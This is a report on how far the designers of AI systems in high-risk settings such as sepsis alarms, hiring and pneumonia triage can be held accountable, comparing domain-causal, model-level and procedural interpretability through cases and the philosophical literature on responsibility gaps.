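# Accountability of AI designers in high-risk settings and the interpretability it requires

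## Accountability, high-risk AI and three kinds of interpretability

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to decide which hospital patients need urgent treatment, who gets a loan and when a car should brake. Regulators, courts and the public expect the people who build these systems to answer for the results, but the builders often cannot explain why a system gave a particular output. Most of these systems are made with machine learning, in which a program adjusts a large set of numbers until its outputs fit past examples. The builders do not write out the rules, and people cannot read the resulting numbers as reasons. Interpretability usually means how well people can understand such a system. It is less clear what someone has to understand before the builders count as accountable.

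### Accountability as a relation

Much of the writing on AI accountability borrows its definition from public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens about the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever is entitled to demand an account, such as a regulator, a court, a customer or a person affected by a decision. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

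Bovens meant this definition to be narrow. A firm that publishes test results for its product is transparent, but he would not call it accountable unless a particular body could question it about those results. The part about consequences is the most disputed. Some scholars think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens disagreed, arguing that without possible sanctions the actor is only handing over information. He still preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may be very effective at getting people redress. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applied the scheme to AI and was stricter about sanctions, holding that there is no accountability without them. In Kun's version, the forum questions a responsible party about the AI. The process is meant to protect users from future errors, so it should end in changes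 to the system.

Accountability differs from blame and liability, though ordinary speech does not separate them. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) found that answerability, the duty to give reasons to someone entitled to ask for them, is at the core of the many competing accounts of accountability. Blaming someone means judging that their conduct deserves censure, while liability is a legal duty to compensate. A manufacturer that took every reasonable care may still have to answer an inspector's questions about a death. Under strict liability, where the law requires payment without proof of carelessness, it may also have to pay, even though nobody did anything blameworthy. *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi) gives strict liability as one case in which a party is accountable without being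 morally responsible. It also notes that people can hold themselves responsible in conscience without being accountable, because accountability requires answering to someone else. Whether AI also creates "responsibility gaps", harms for which nobody can fairly bear responsibility, is a separate dispute.

### Designers, deployers and high-risk settings

In this report, designers are the people and firms that specify, train, test and release an AI system. A deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital or a bank, that uses the system in its own work. The EU AI Act's term "provider" is close to "designer". According to the Act's definitions, as reproduced by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name.

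One organisation can both design and deploy a system. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes Sepsis Watch, which a team at Duke University built for the university's own hospital and went on maintaining under the motto "we built it, we own it". In other cases the two roles are hard to separate. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) examines the model's second version at four American health systems. At each one, the model was tuned on local patient records before it went live, so the hospitals' data shaped the product they deployed. Bovens calls the difficulty of working out who contributed what "the problem of many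 hands". Courts and inspectors often get round it by holding the whole organisation to account.

A setting is high-risk, in the ordinary sense, when errors can seriously harm people's health, safety, livelihood or rights. The AI Act's category is narrower. It covers systems for certain listed uses, such as employment, education or access to essential services, and systems embedded in products that other EU law already regulates. The duties for these systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for the products, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

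### Opacity

Many of the systems at issue are neural networks, which consist of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it and computes

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are weights that training has fixed, b is a constant and f is a simple function, for instance one that turns every negative sum into zero. Anyone who holds the network's file can read each weight and redo each sum.

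That does not tell them why the network gave its output. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, explain that so many units interact in such complex ways that scientists who know every weight still cannot easily match the units' activity to features they recognise in the data. The network may have no unit that corresponds to "falling blood pressure" or to anything else a doctor would name. The calculation also has too many steps for a person to follow in a reasonable time. A network is opaque when people can inspect its calculations but cannot grasp the reasons for its output.

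The phrase "black box" covers both models that are kept secret and models that are hard to understand even when disclosed. Epic's first sepsis model was proprietary, but it was a regression, which gives each input a fixed weight and combines the weighted inputs into a score. Anybody with the list of weights could see how much each input counted. A court can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, but if it ordered a firm to hand over a neural network, it would receive a very long list of numbers that don't readily show how the network reaches its results. Epic's second version falls between a regression and a neural network in how easy it is to understand. It adds up the results of many decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no tests. A person can follow one small tree, but following the sum of a great many is much harder.

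### Why did the alarm miss her?

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and treatment works best early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) draws on research that associates each hour of delay with a 4 per cent increase in mortality. Hospitals therefore use software that monitors patients' records and raises an alarm. Wong and colleagues report that by August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's software, which gives each patient a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes.

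These alarms miss some patients. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) summarised a test of the first version of Epic's sepsis model on hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred, or 67 per cent.

In a hypothetical case, a 68-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a kidney infection. The hospital uses an alarm that combines features of real ones. It is a neural network that scores her using her age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results and the drugs staff have ordered. Her score is 22, below the threshold of 30 at which the hospital has set the alarm to alert a nurse. Six hours later a doctor finds her confused, with failing kidneys. Her family asks why the alarm missed her.

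A physician might reply that the woman takes a beta-blocker, a heart drug that slows the pulse. Her heart did not race as it does in most people with sepsis, so she looked less ill than she was. This answer draws on domain-causal interpretability, the ability to explain an output by causes in the field of application, here physiology and the action of drugs. Doctors can check such an answer against what they know and act on it with the next patient who takes the same drug. But it requires causal knowledge, which is incomplete for sepsis. Sendak and colleagues point out that researchers only partly understand when and why sepsis develops, that it has no universally accepted definition, and that experts who review the same cases often disagree about the diagnosis. The answer also explains only the woman's condition so far, not the alarm, because it does not establish that the network used her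 pulse.

An engineer who analysed the network might find that the slow pulse barely affected the score, which was low because nobody had ordered antibiotics. This explanation comes from model-level interpretability, the ability to explain which inputs or internal parts of the model produced an output. It may be true of the network and still make poor medical sense. Doctors order antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so an alarm that relies on those orders will tend to stay silent for patients whom nobody has yet suspected, who need it most. Epic's first version did use antibiotics as a predictor, and Wong and colleagues list this among the possible reasons for its poor performance. In the invented case, the physician and the engineer can both be right, since a slow pulse may be why nobody suspected sepsis and so why nobody ordered the drugs, but either could also be right without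 the other.

A third reply would draw on the designers' files. The designers had trained the network to predict which patients the hospital would later bill for sepsis, and the hospital had chosen a threshold of 30 knowing that four in ten septic patients would score below it. A reply like this requires procedural interpretability, which is the ability to explain and justify how people specified, trained, tested, released and monitored the system.

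Both of those decisions have real counterparts. After the Michigan test, one of the investigators criticised Epic for defining sepsis by billing codes alone, which he called "imprecise" in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The NHLBI's summary gives a slightly different account, in which the developer based its definition on sepsis-related treatment and care. In both accounts, the target was partly a record of what staff had done, and a model that fits such a record well can still miss patients whose sepsis the staff overlooked.

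Wong and colleagues compared their four health systems using, for each, the threshold score that would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases. That threshold was 14 at one system and 37 at another. Only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients who reached it went on to develop sepsis. A lower threshold would catch more cases, but it would also send nurses to many more patients who do not have sepsis. So an alarm can miss a patient while every part of it works as intended, because somebody chose to accept some missed cases in exchange for fewer false alarms. That person can be asked to defend the choice.

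Some of these choices are not recorded in the model. On the developer's advice, Wong and colleagues discarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, because the scores varied too much. This excluded between 9.8 and 30.1 per cent of sepsis cases from the analysis, depending on the site, so the published accuracy figures do not cover them. If a hospital applies the same rule to its live alerts, a patient can go unflagged because of an instruction that studying the network's weights would not reveal.

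### An unsettled vocabulary

The literature has no agreed terminology. Williams and colleagues reviewed many policy documents and found different names used for the same idea and the same name used for different ideas. Philosophers also disagree about the terms. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that neural networks are explainable however complex they get, because the standard philosophical accounts of scientific explanation still apply to them. On their view, complexity makes an explanation harder for people to understand, and "interpretation" means turning an explanation into one that is easier to understand. Beisbart and Räz find this rather stipulative. They reply that computer scientists who want interpretability do not usually have an explanation that needs simplifying, but are still trying to understand the model in the first place. They would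 treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as one idea.

Erasmus and colleagues are surely right that an explanation can be beyond the understanding of the person who receives it, and for accountability this matters more than the choice of words. A forum cannot judge an account it cannot follow. A full printout of the alarm's arithmetic would be accurate but would not fulfil anyone's duty to explain.

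"Domain-causal", "model-level" and "procedural" are labels for sorting this literature, and many of the authors they cover use other terms. The first covers what older research on expert systems called domain models. Swartout's (1983) *XPLAIN* used a "domain model" of facts about the field and a set of "domain principles" about what to do to generate a program that gives medical advice. It then used the record of that process to justify the program's code. The second label covers most of what computer scientists call explaining a model. The third covers explanations of design, in which developers document their technical choices and give reasons for them. The categories overlap. Swartout's justifications, for example, were medical in content but came from a record of how the program was built.

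Procedural interpretability is also easy to confuse with procedural justice, which is the fairness of how a decision is reached, apart from its result. A hospital could document and defend every choice behind its alarm, but the procedure would arguably still be unfair if patients had no chance to correct mistakes in the records the alarm uses.

The designers of the alarm may have to explain why it missed the patient to the inspector who decides whether hospitals can go on using it, to the doctors and nurses who work with it, to the patient herself and perhaps to a court. Bovens observed that different forums generally want different kinds of information and apply different standards of conduct. The Duke team told clinical staff in an information sheet that its model was not interpretable and that it gave no rationale for high scores. The team relied instead on documentation, tests on local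 patients and an outside board to monitor safety. It is much less obvious whether that would satisfy a court or a patient, which leaves the question of which kind of interpretability each forum needs.

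## The argument that accountability needs interpretability

It is common to think that designers can answer for an AI system only if they can explain its outputs. The reasoning behind this view has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The designers of an opaque system cannot foresee its particular outputs or explain them afterwards.
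3. The designers therefore lack the knowledge or the control that responsibility for those outputs requires.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold them to account when an output causes harm.

The designers of the sepsis alarm did not know that it would miss the woman with the kidney infection, and they cannot tell from the network's weights why it did. If the argument is sound, her family has no fair complaint against them. Critics of opaque AI use the argument as a reason to keep such systems out of important decisions, but a manufacturer could equally use it as a defence.

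The first step is hard to dispute in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that it makes no sense to blame a person for an accident she could not have avoided by acting differently. But the argument depends on two unstated assumptions. Step 3 follows only if the "relevant facts" include each particular output, and step 4 follows only if holding someone to account is the same as holding them responsible in the sense of step 1.

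### Nissenbaum's barriers and Matthias's gap

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum started from Joel Feinberg's theory that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it by acting in a faulty way. She feared that computing would hide both the cause and the fault, so that nobody would step forward to answer for the harm. With Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, she later revised her account for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022).

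Nissenbaum named four barriers to accountability. The first is the problem of many hands, which Bovens also describes. The second is the habit of calling errors "bugs", which makes them sound like natural hazards when they may be somebody's poor work. The third is that people blame the computer itself, which she compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The fourth is that software firms own their products but use licence terms to disclaim liability for them.

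Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning raises these barriers. One team may choose the data, another the type of model and a third the version to release, and they often start from a model that another company trained. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on the language models behind chatbots, describes developers who depend on other firms' closed models, search components and moderation filters. It is also harder to call an error a fault, because experts consider it normal for any statistical model to misclassify some cases.

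Nissenbaum's four barriers can all arise with software that any programmer can read, and opacity is not one of them. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*, a University of Texas case study, applies them to a radiation-therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, partly because of faults in conventional code. Interpretable models would not remove these barriers. On Nissenbaum's account, somebody is usually at fault, and the difficulty is finding them or getting them to admit it.

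Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when machines learn, there may be nobody at fault. He observed that an operating manual ordinarily transfers control of a machine, and responsibility with it, from the manufacturer to the user. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

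Matthias thought that learning machines break this arrangement. He imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted this wait, because the lift had changed its own settings while in use. A lift that learns by trial and error also has to make some errors. The people who run the building do not control what the lift does either. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

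His argument is strongest for machines that go on learning after delivery, since the manufacturer cannot test the version that will cause the harm. It is weaker for the sepsis alarm, whose weights stay the same once training ends. Its designers can run the same network on the records of thousands of past patients and learn a good deal about how it will behave, even though they still cannot tell why it produces a given output.

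### Foreseeing an output or a kind of failure

Blame does not usually require foreseeing exactly what will happen. A cook who leaves chicken out overnight cannot say which customer will fall ill, but most people would still blame the cook because illness was likely.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, makes this point about AI with an invented case. An engineer builds an autonomous vehicle whose behaviour she cannot predict with any precision. She deploys it without trying to identify or reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. Königs thinks she is plainly responsible, because she should have done more to foresee and limit the harm. He infers that a responsibility gap can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious.

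This leaves people who believe in gaps with a dilemma. If they say a machine's autonomy excuses even carelessness, their view is very implausible. If they accept that it does not, they have to identify other conduct that it excuses but that would be blameworthy with a conventional machine. Königs thinks nobody has specified such conduct, though he does not rule out that it exists.

Matthias anticipated part of this objection. In a footnote he allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without warning of their dangers, but he called this "a different point". In another footnote he argued that statistical foresight does not help to settle who is responsible, because even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors. But society holds other professionals responsible without such guarantees. As Kroll pointed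 out in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), doctors cannot foresee how every treatment will turn out, and society still punishes those who fall below the accepted standard of care.

Deciding how broadly to describe a "kind" of failure is harder, because designers foresee every failure if the description is as broad as "the alarm will miss some patients" and none if it is narrow enough. A sensible test is whether knowing the description would have allowed someone to take a precaution. "The alarm tends to miss patients who have not been given antibiotics" passes, because a designer who knew this could have removed antibiotics from the inputs or warned the hospital.

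Designers can also use a known error rate as an excuse. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detection system that is 94 per cent accurate in tests. If it does as well in use, the developers can say they expected the mistakes, and if it does worse, they can call the shortfall a bug. Designers who rely on an error rate therefore have to explain why it is acceptable and show how they would notice if it changed.

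One of Matthias's examples shows what such a defence might look like. He discusses a program for finding lung cancer in biopsy images where there is no experienced pathologist. Its makers designed it to be very unlikely to miss a cancer, which led to more false alarms. Matthias concluded that the programmer had done the best he could and was not responsible for the false alarms. But to reach that conclusion, Matthias had to explain what the programmer chose and why, and a forum would ask for the same explanation. The forum might accept it, or might object that false diagnoses do a lot of damage where there is no expert to correct them.

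### When ignorance is no excuse

Ignorance excuses people only if it was reasonable for them not to know. Philosophers call ignorance culpable when people ought to have found out. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) apply this to organisations, which may remain responsible despite their lack of understanding if they were obliged to develop or obtain the knowledge.

Kroll goes further and argues that opacity is itself a choice. He calls it a "category error" to describe a system as beyond understanding, because this treats the machine as the thing to question and overlooks the people who built it. They decided what it was for and judged it good enough to use, and they must have had some reason for that judgement, which others can ask them to give. Some developers apply a learning method to whatever data they have, without considering what the result ought to capture.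 Kroll thinks they have created the opacity themselves, and he calls releasing an inadequate system "malpractice".

Kroll gives the example of a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed applicants. Good clothes may correlate with a high income, but they do not make anyone creditworthy, and an applicant could borrow a suit. He expects a proper review to reject such a model before it is used, whether or not the lender can explain each of its scores.

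Kroll's argument is convincing about systems as a whole but less so about single outputs. Someone can know what the alarm's designers wanted and how it performed in tests without knowing why this woman scored 22. Kroll also claims that people can always examine and explain a system's mechanisms, which is hard to reconcile with what Beisbart and Räz say about neural networks. The claim looks even weaker for the largest models. Lazar writes in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that researchers do not know why these models acquire some of their abilities and cannot predict which others will appear as the models grow.

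Whether designers are to blame for choosing an opaque model depends on the alternatives. Matthias thought that simple, checkable programs could not do jobs such as automated diagnosis and traffic control. If an opaque alarm catches many more cases of sepsis than one that doctors can follow, the designers may well be right to choose it. But they can justify that choice only if they have compared the two.

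A current American lawsuit depends on what an organisation knew about its algorithm. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a class action that families of deceased patients brought in 2023 against the health insurer UnitedHealth. The families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied patients care that their physicians had approved. They also allege that the company knew the tool had a 90 per cent error rate and kept using it because fewer than 1 per cent of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was a guide and never determined coverage.

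In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered the company to produce policies, training materials, employee performance records and information about its internal AI review board, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*. Records like these could show what people at the company knew and what they told staff to do, even if nobody could explain any of the algorithm's outputs. A court could order an AI designer to produce similar records.

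### Blame, compensation and the duty to answer

Some harms will remain that no reasonable test would have revealed. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, accept that nobody may be to blame for these harms, but deny that this is a responsibility gap. Where blame is appropriate, they think it falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think it matters more whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. Matthias himself accepted that some accidents are nobody's fault. He wrote that if a technician steering a rover from Earth loses it in a Martian sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost.

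Königs adds that responsibility gaps, if they exist, are not much to worry about. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that this makes no sense, because calling something a gap in responsibility already implies that it matters. Their disagreement is partly about the word "gap". Königs defines a gap as a case in which nobody is responsible because of a system's autonomy, which leaves open whether somebody ought to be.

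Someone may owe compensation for a harm even if nobody is to blame for it. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), separates the question of who is to blame from that of who must compensate the victim. It argues that the two questions require different information and that answering one does not settle the other. It then considers how far opacity interferes with answering each.

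Deciding whether someone is to blame for harm can take more information than deciding whether they should pay for it. Suppose a driver skids on ice she could not have seen and knocks down a neighbour's wall. To decide whether she is to blame, the neighbour would have to know how fast she was going and what she could see. Knowing that her car hit the wall may be enough to decide whether she should pay for it. Likewise, strict liability can require a designer to pay without proof of what the designer knew. Opacity therefore seems more likely to hinder blame than compensation, although it can make it harder to show that the system caused the harm.

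Neither question covers answerability, the duty to give reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) defends a form of this duty that applies regardless of fault. The paper is about people who delegate work to AI agents, programs that carry out long series of actions on someone's behalf. In its example, a researcher's agent handles dozens of messages an hour, far more than she could check. She still has to answer for what it does because she had the chance to set its rules and limits beforehand. The same reasoning seems to apply at least as well to designers, who usually have more opportunity than anyone else to take precautions.

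Designers may therefore owe an account before anyone knows whether they are to blame. A forum often cannot decide about blame until it has heard the account. The opacity argument wrongly reverses this order, moving from the conclusion that designers are not responsible to the conclusion that they need not give an account.

*No One to Blame* (2026) warns against directing accountability at actors who cannot meaningfully bear it. For example, a junior engineer who adjusted one part of the alarm could not say why the firm released it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) is more confident that someone can always be held accountable, because human intentions shape every layer of a machine learning system. Those intentions are a reasonable guide to whom a forum should question, but they do not show that anyone did something wrong, since someone can intend to build a good alarm,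 take every care and still produce one that misses a patient.

### Explaining what people did and why

If designers have to answer for their own conduct, they have to explain that conduct. Lazar likewise holds that the things that need explaining are acts and decisions, such as whom a bank considers creditworthy or which posts a platform removes. One can explain an act causally, by describing the procedures people followed and the options they had, or one can give the reasons for which they acted. Lazar argues that when people use computer systems to govern others, the governed must be able to tell whether that power is legitimate, which requires that the powerful be able to explain their decisions.

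He mentions COMPAS, a program that American courts use to help decide whether to detain people before trial. The head of the company that makes it could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling its engineers to apply a different definition of fairness. An explanation limited to the program's inputs and weights would omit that instruction. To hold anyone to account for the program's effects, a forum would need a causal explanation that included the people who shaped it.

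However, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that people who have to act on a single output need an explanation of it. They imagine Herbert, a manager who turns down a Black woman called April for a job because of her race and gender. Herbert is clearly to blame. But if a fully automated system ranks April last for the same reasons, perhaps nobody is to blame, because nobody could foresee that it would discriminate.

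Baum, Mantel and colleagues propose that the system make a recommendation and Herbert make the decision. He can be responsible for following a recommendation only if he is in a position to know what he is doing, and he cannot learn from a bare ranking that it depends on April's race. He needs the reasons for the recommendation, the considerations that are supposed to count for or against hiring her, so that he can compare them with his own. This matters most when his judgment differs from the system's recommendation. They also consider whether the company that developed the system could take the blame instead, but object that employers would then have little incentive to use it carefully.

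This is a good argument for giving Herbert an explanation, because he has to decide April's case. The designers decided how to build the system and whether to sell it for hiring, and they could answer for those decisions without being able to explain April's ranking. But if they expect someone like Herbert to catch discriminatory recommendations, they should be able to say how he is supposed to do it. That may be difficult, since it is not obvious that anything inside a neural network corresponds to a reason.

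### Questions a designer must be able to answer

The opacity argument shows that designers need to understand their systems well enough to foresee preventable failures, which may require interpretability. It does not show that they must be able to explain every output before anyone can hold them to account. To foresee that the sepsis alarm would miss patients whom nobody yet suspected of having the condition, its designers had to discover that the network relied on antibiotic orders, which takes some model-level interpretability. They also had to know why doctors order antibiotics, which is domain-causal knowledge. If a practicable test would have revealed the problem, their failure to run it does not excuse them.

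Most of what designers have to explain, though, is procedural. Kroll wants policy to make known the assumptions and choices behind a system and the grounds on which people judged it adequate. *LAAF* expects developers to justify their choice of model and data, their evaluation and their handling of known limitations. Together with the arguments above, this suggests a list of questions that designers should be able to answer even when nobody can explain a particular output:

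- Who made the main decisions about the system, including the decision to use parts from other firms?
- What did they train it to predict, and why did they think this was close enough to what its users need to know?
- What kinds of failure did they expect, how often, and who would be harmed?
- How did they look for failures they did not expect, and what did they leave untested?
- If they chose an opaque model, what did they compare it with, and how much better was it?
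- Why did they consider the remaining errors acceptable?
- What did they tell deployers and users about the system's limits?
- How would they find out that it was failing in use, and who could change or withdraw it?

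## Explaining an output by causes in the world

Designers who have to defend what they trained a system to predict soon have to discuss the field in which it works. The physician who blamed the missed sepsis alarm on a beta-blocker did this, using facts about hearts and drugs that are true regardless of the alarm. Researchers wanted medical programs to give such explanations well before machine learning reached hospitals, when programmers still wrote the rules by hand.

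### Swartout's digitalis adviser

Swartout worked on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows ran the program and asked him questions aloud. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis.

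The program could only describe its own steps. If a patient's blood calcium was above 10, it could display that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75, but it held no information about why calcium mattered. Swartout compared this to following a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for, which can still produce a good cake. But he wanted users to notice when a program was advising on cases outside its competence, and for that they needed the reasons behind its rules.

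When William Swartout's program XPLAIN asked for a patient's potassium level and the user typed "why?", it answered with a chain of causes. Low potassium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can bring on ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. Too much of the heart drug digitalis has the same effect, so the program lowered the dose when potassium was low. It took the facts about potassium and digitalis from its domain model, and the decision to lower the dose from a domain principle, roughly that a patient with a condition that adds to a drug's dangers should get less of the drug.

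Swartout called an answer like this a justification. He could produce one because people who write a rule by hand normally have a reason for it, and XPLAIN recorded those reasons. The sepsis alarm's weights were learned by machine. No doctor or programmer decided how much weight it should give to antibiotic orders, so there is no medical reasoning to record, and anyone who wants a justification has to work it out afterwards.

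### The engineer and the physician

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London asked which experts could meet Swartout's standard. A structural engineer can, because she knows how strong her materials are and what loads a bridge must bear, and she can calculate how a design will behave before anyone builds it. She can tell a town council why a pillar has to stand where it does and which features the council may change to save money or improve the view. London agreed that such explanations help people hold experts to account, because people who understand the reasons for a decision can judge whether it was a good one.

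Physicians often cannot explain how the treatments they prescribe work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they are still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods. They still had good reason to use both drugs, because patients who took them got better.

London's examples separate two kinds of causal knowledge that Swartout's domain model combined: knowing what effect an action has and knowing the mechanism that produces it. The engineer knows both, but doctors knew the effect of aspirin long before they knew its mechanism.

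### Predicting and intervening

There is a standard notation for knowledge of effects. A predictive model estimates

P(Y | X),

which is the probability of an outcome Y among cases in which someone observes X. Advice on what to do needs

P(Y | do(X)),

which is the probability of Y if someone steps in and brings X about. The "do" comes from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

One thing can predict another without causing it. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of chocolate, since countries that eat more of it tend to win more Nobel prizes per head. A country's chocolate consumption is enough for a fair guess at its prizes, but no government could win more of them by handing out chocolate. A common cause, perhaps prosperity, probably raises both. Statisticians call this a confounder.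 A randomised trial removes confounders by assigning the treatment by chance, so that nothing about the people involved can influence who gets it.

Ganguly and colleagues describe a "ladder of causation" with three rungs, seeing, doing and imagining, and they place most of today's machine learning on the lowest. The top rung, imagining, is for questions about what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently. For example, the family in the sepsis case might ask whether the woman's kidneys would have failed if the alarm had gone off.

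### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s a large research project tested whether machine learning could tell which pneumonia patients needed hospital care and which could safely recover at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one set of records they scored 0.86 on a common measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, whose weights people can read, scored 0.77. The researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

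They were worried because another, more readable model had learned from the records that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because doctors considered these patients to be in great danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But a hospital that sent asthmatics home because of their low death rate would be withdrawing the treatment that had kept it low.

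Some invented figures show how this can happen. They simplify the decision to whether a patient gets intensive care.

| | Share given intensive care | Mortality with it | Mortality without it | Mortality in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with asthma | 95% | 5% | 20% | 5.75% |
| Other patients | 10% | 4% | 12% | 11.2% |

The last column is an average of the two before it, weighted by how many patients got each kind of care:

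asthma: 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20% = 5.75%

others: 0.10 × 4% + 0.90 × 12% = 11.2%

A model trained on these records would correctly learn that asthmatics die about half as often as other patients. But the hospital needs to know who would be in danger without intensive care, and there the order is reversed, at 20 per cent against 12. In the notation,

P(death | asthma) = 5.75%

P(death | asthma, do(no intensive care)) = 20%.

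The figures for the other patients also differ slightly (11.2 and 12 per cent). As London pointed out, every patient's outcome in such records depends partly on the care they got, so the problem extends beyond asthma.

The 20 per cent figure rests on the assumption of no unobserved confounding. Only one in twenty of the asthmatics went without intensive care, and a fifth of those died. To conclude that a fifth of all asthmatics would die without it, one has to assume that these patients did not differ from the rest in any other way that affects survival. This is doubtful, because doctors probably withheld intensive care from the asthmatics who looked least ill. If the other nineteen in twenty would have died at a rate of 30 per cent without it, the correct figure is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 30% = 29.5%. Slides by Caruana (2017) mention another possible confounder, that people with asthma often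 seek care sooner. Patients who come in early may be less likely to need intensive care and more likely to survive regardless of treatment.

The researchers could have fixed the neural network's handling of asthma, for instance by retraining it without that input. They rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for example, it might have recommended sending them home too. In the logistic regression, they could see the weight on asthma and change it. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained and tested a newer kind of readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the project. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same explanation for these two patterns but wanted to investigate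 before removing either.

A readable model revealed the pattern, but recognising that it was dangerous took medical knowledge. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading even their own model causally. For example, its estimate of risk jumps at around age 67, which could reflect changes in people's lives and insurance when they retire, or an accident of the data.

### London's argument against requiring causal explanations

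London thinks it is a mistake to require explanations of medical AI's results. A causal explanation is only as good as the theory behind it, and medical theories are often incomplete or wrong. For example, surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not. London therefore gives more weight to careful tests of whether something works than to theories of why it should.

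He then argued that interpreting a machine learning model does not supply the theory that medicine lacks, because the model learns associations, which may or may not follow causes. Interpretability may even do harm if doctors mistake a plausible association for a cause. And if designers have to use simpler, less accurate models, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quote his conclusion that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" without firm evidence of benefits that outweigh these risks. They also mention some support for him from a study of citizens' juries, whose members were less inclined to put interpretability before accuracy in healthcare than elsewhere.

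London still wanted designers to be accountable, but by validating their systems for specific uses. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and he thought they should likewise restrict an AI system to tasks where tests have shown it to be accurate and reliable. Developers would test the system on data from several settings and look for the conditions in which it fails. Before release, they would compare it with standard care in trials that measure outcomes important to patients, and they would keep checking it afterwards.

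This argument is persuasive about mechanisms, but a randomised trial against standard care still measures effects. Researchers randomly choose which patients' doctors use the system, then compare how many patients die in each group. This gives them P(death | do(use the system)) even if nobody can explain the result. London therefore demands less theory than Swartout did, but he still expects designers to know what happens when people act on a system's advice.

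London also disagreed that the pneumonia model was biased. The model correctly predicted who would die under existing practice, and a hospital could have used it to find patients who needed more care than they were getting. It would go wrong only if someone used it to decide who could do without treatment, which is a causal question nobody had tested it on.

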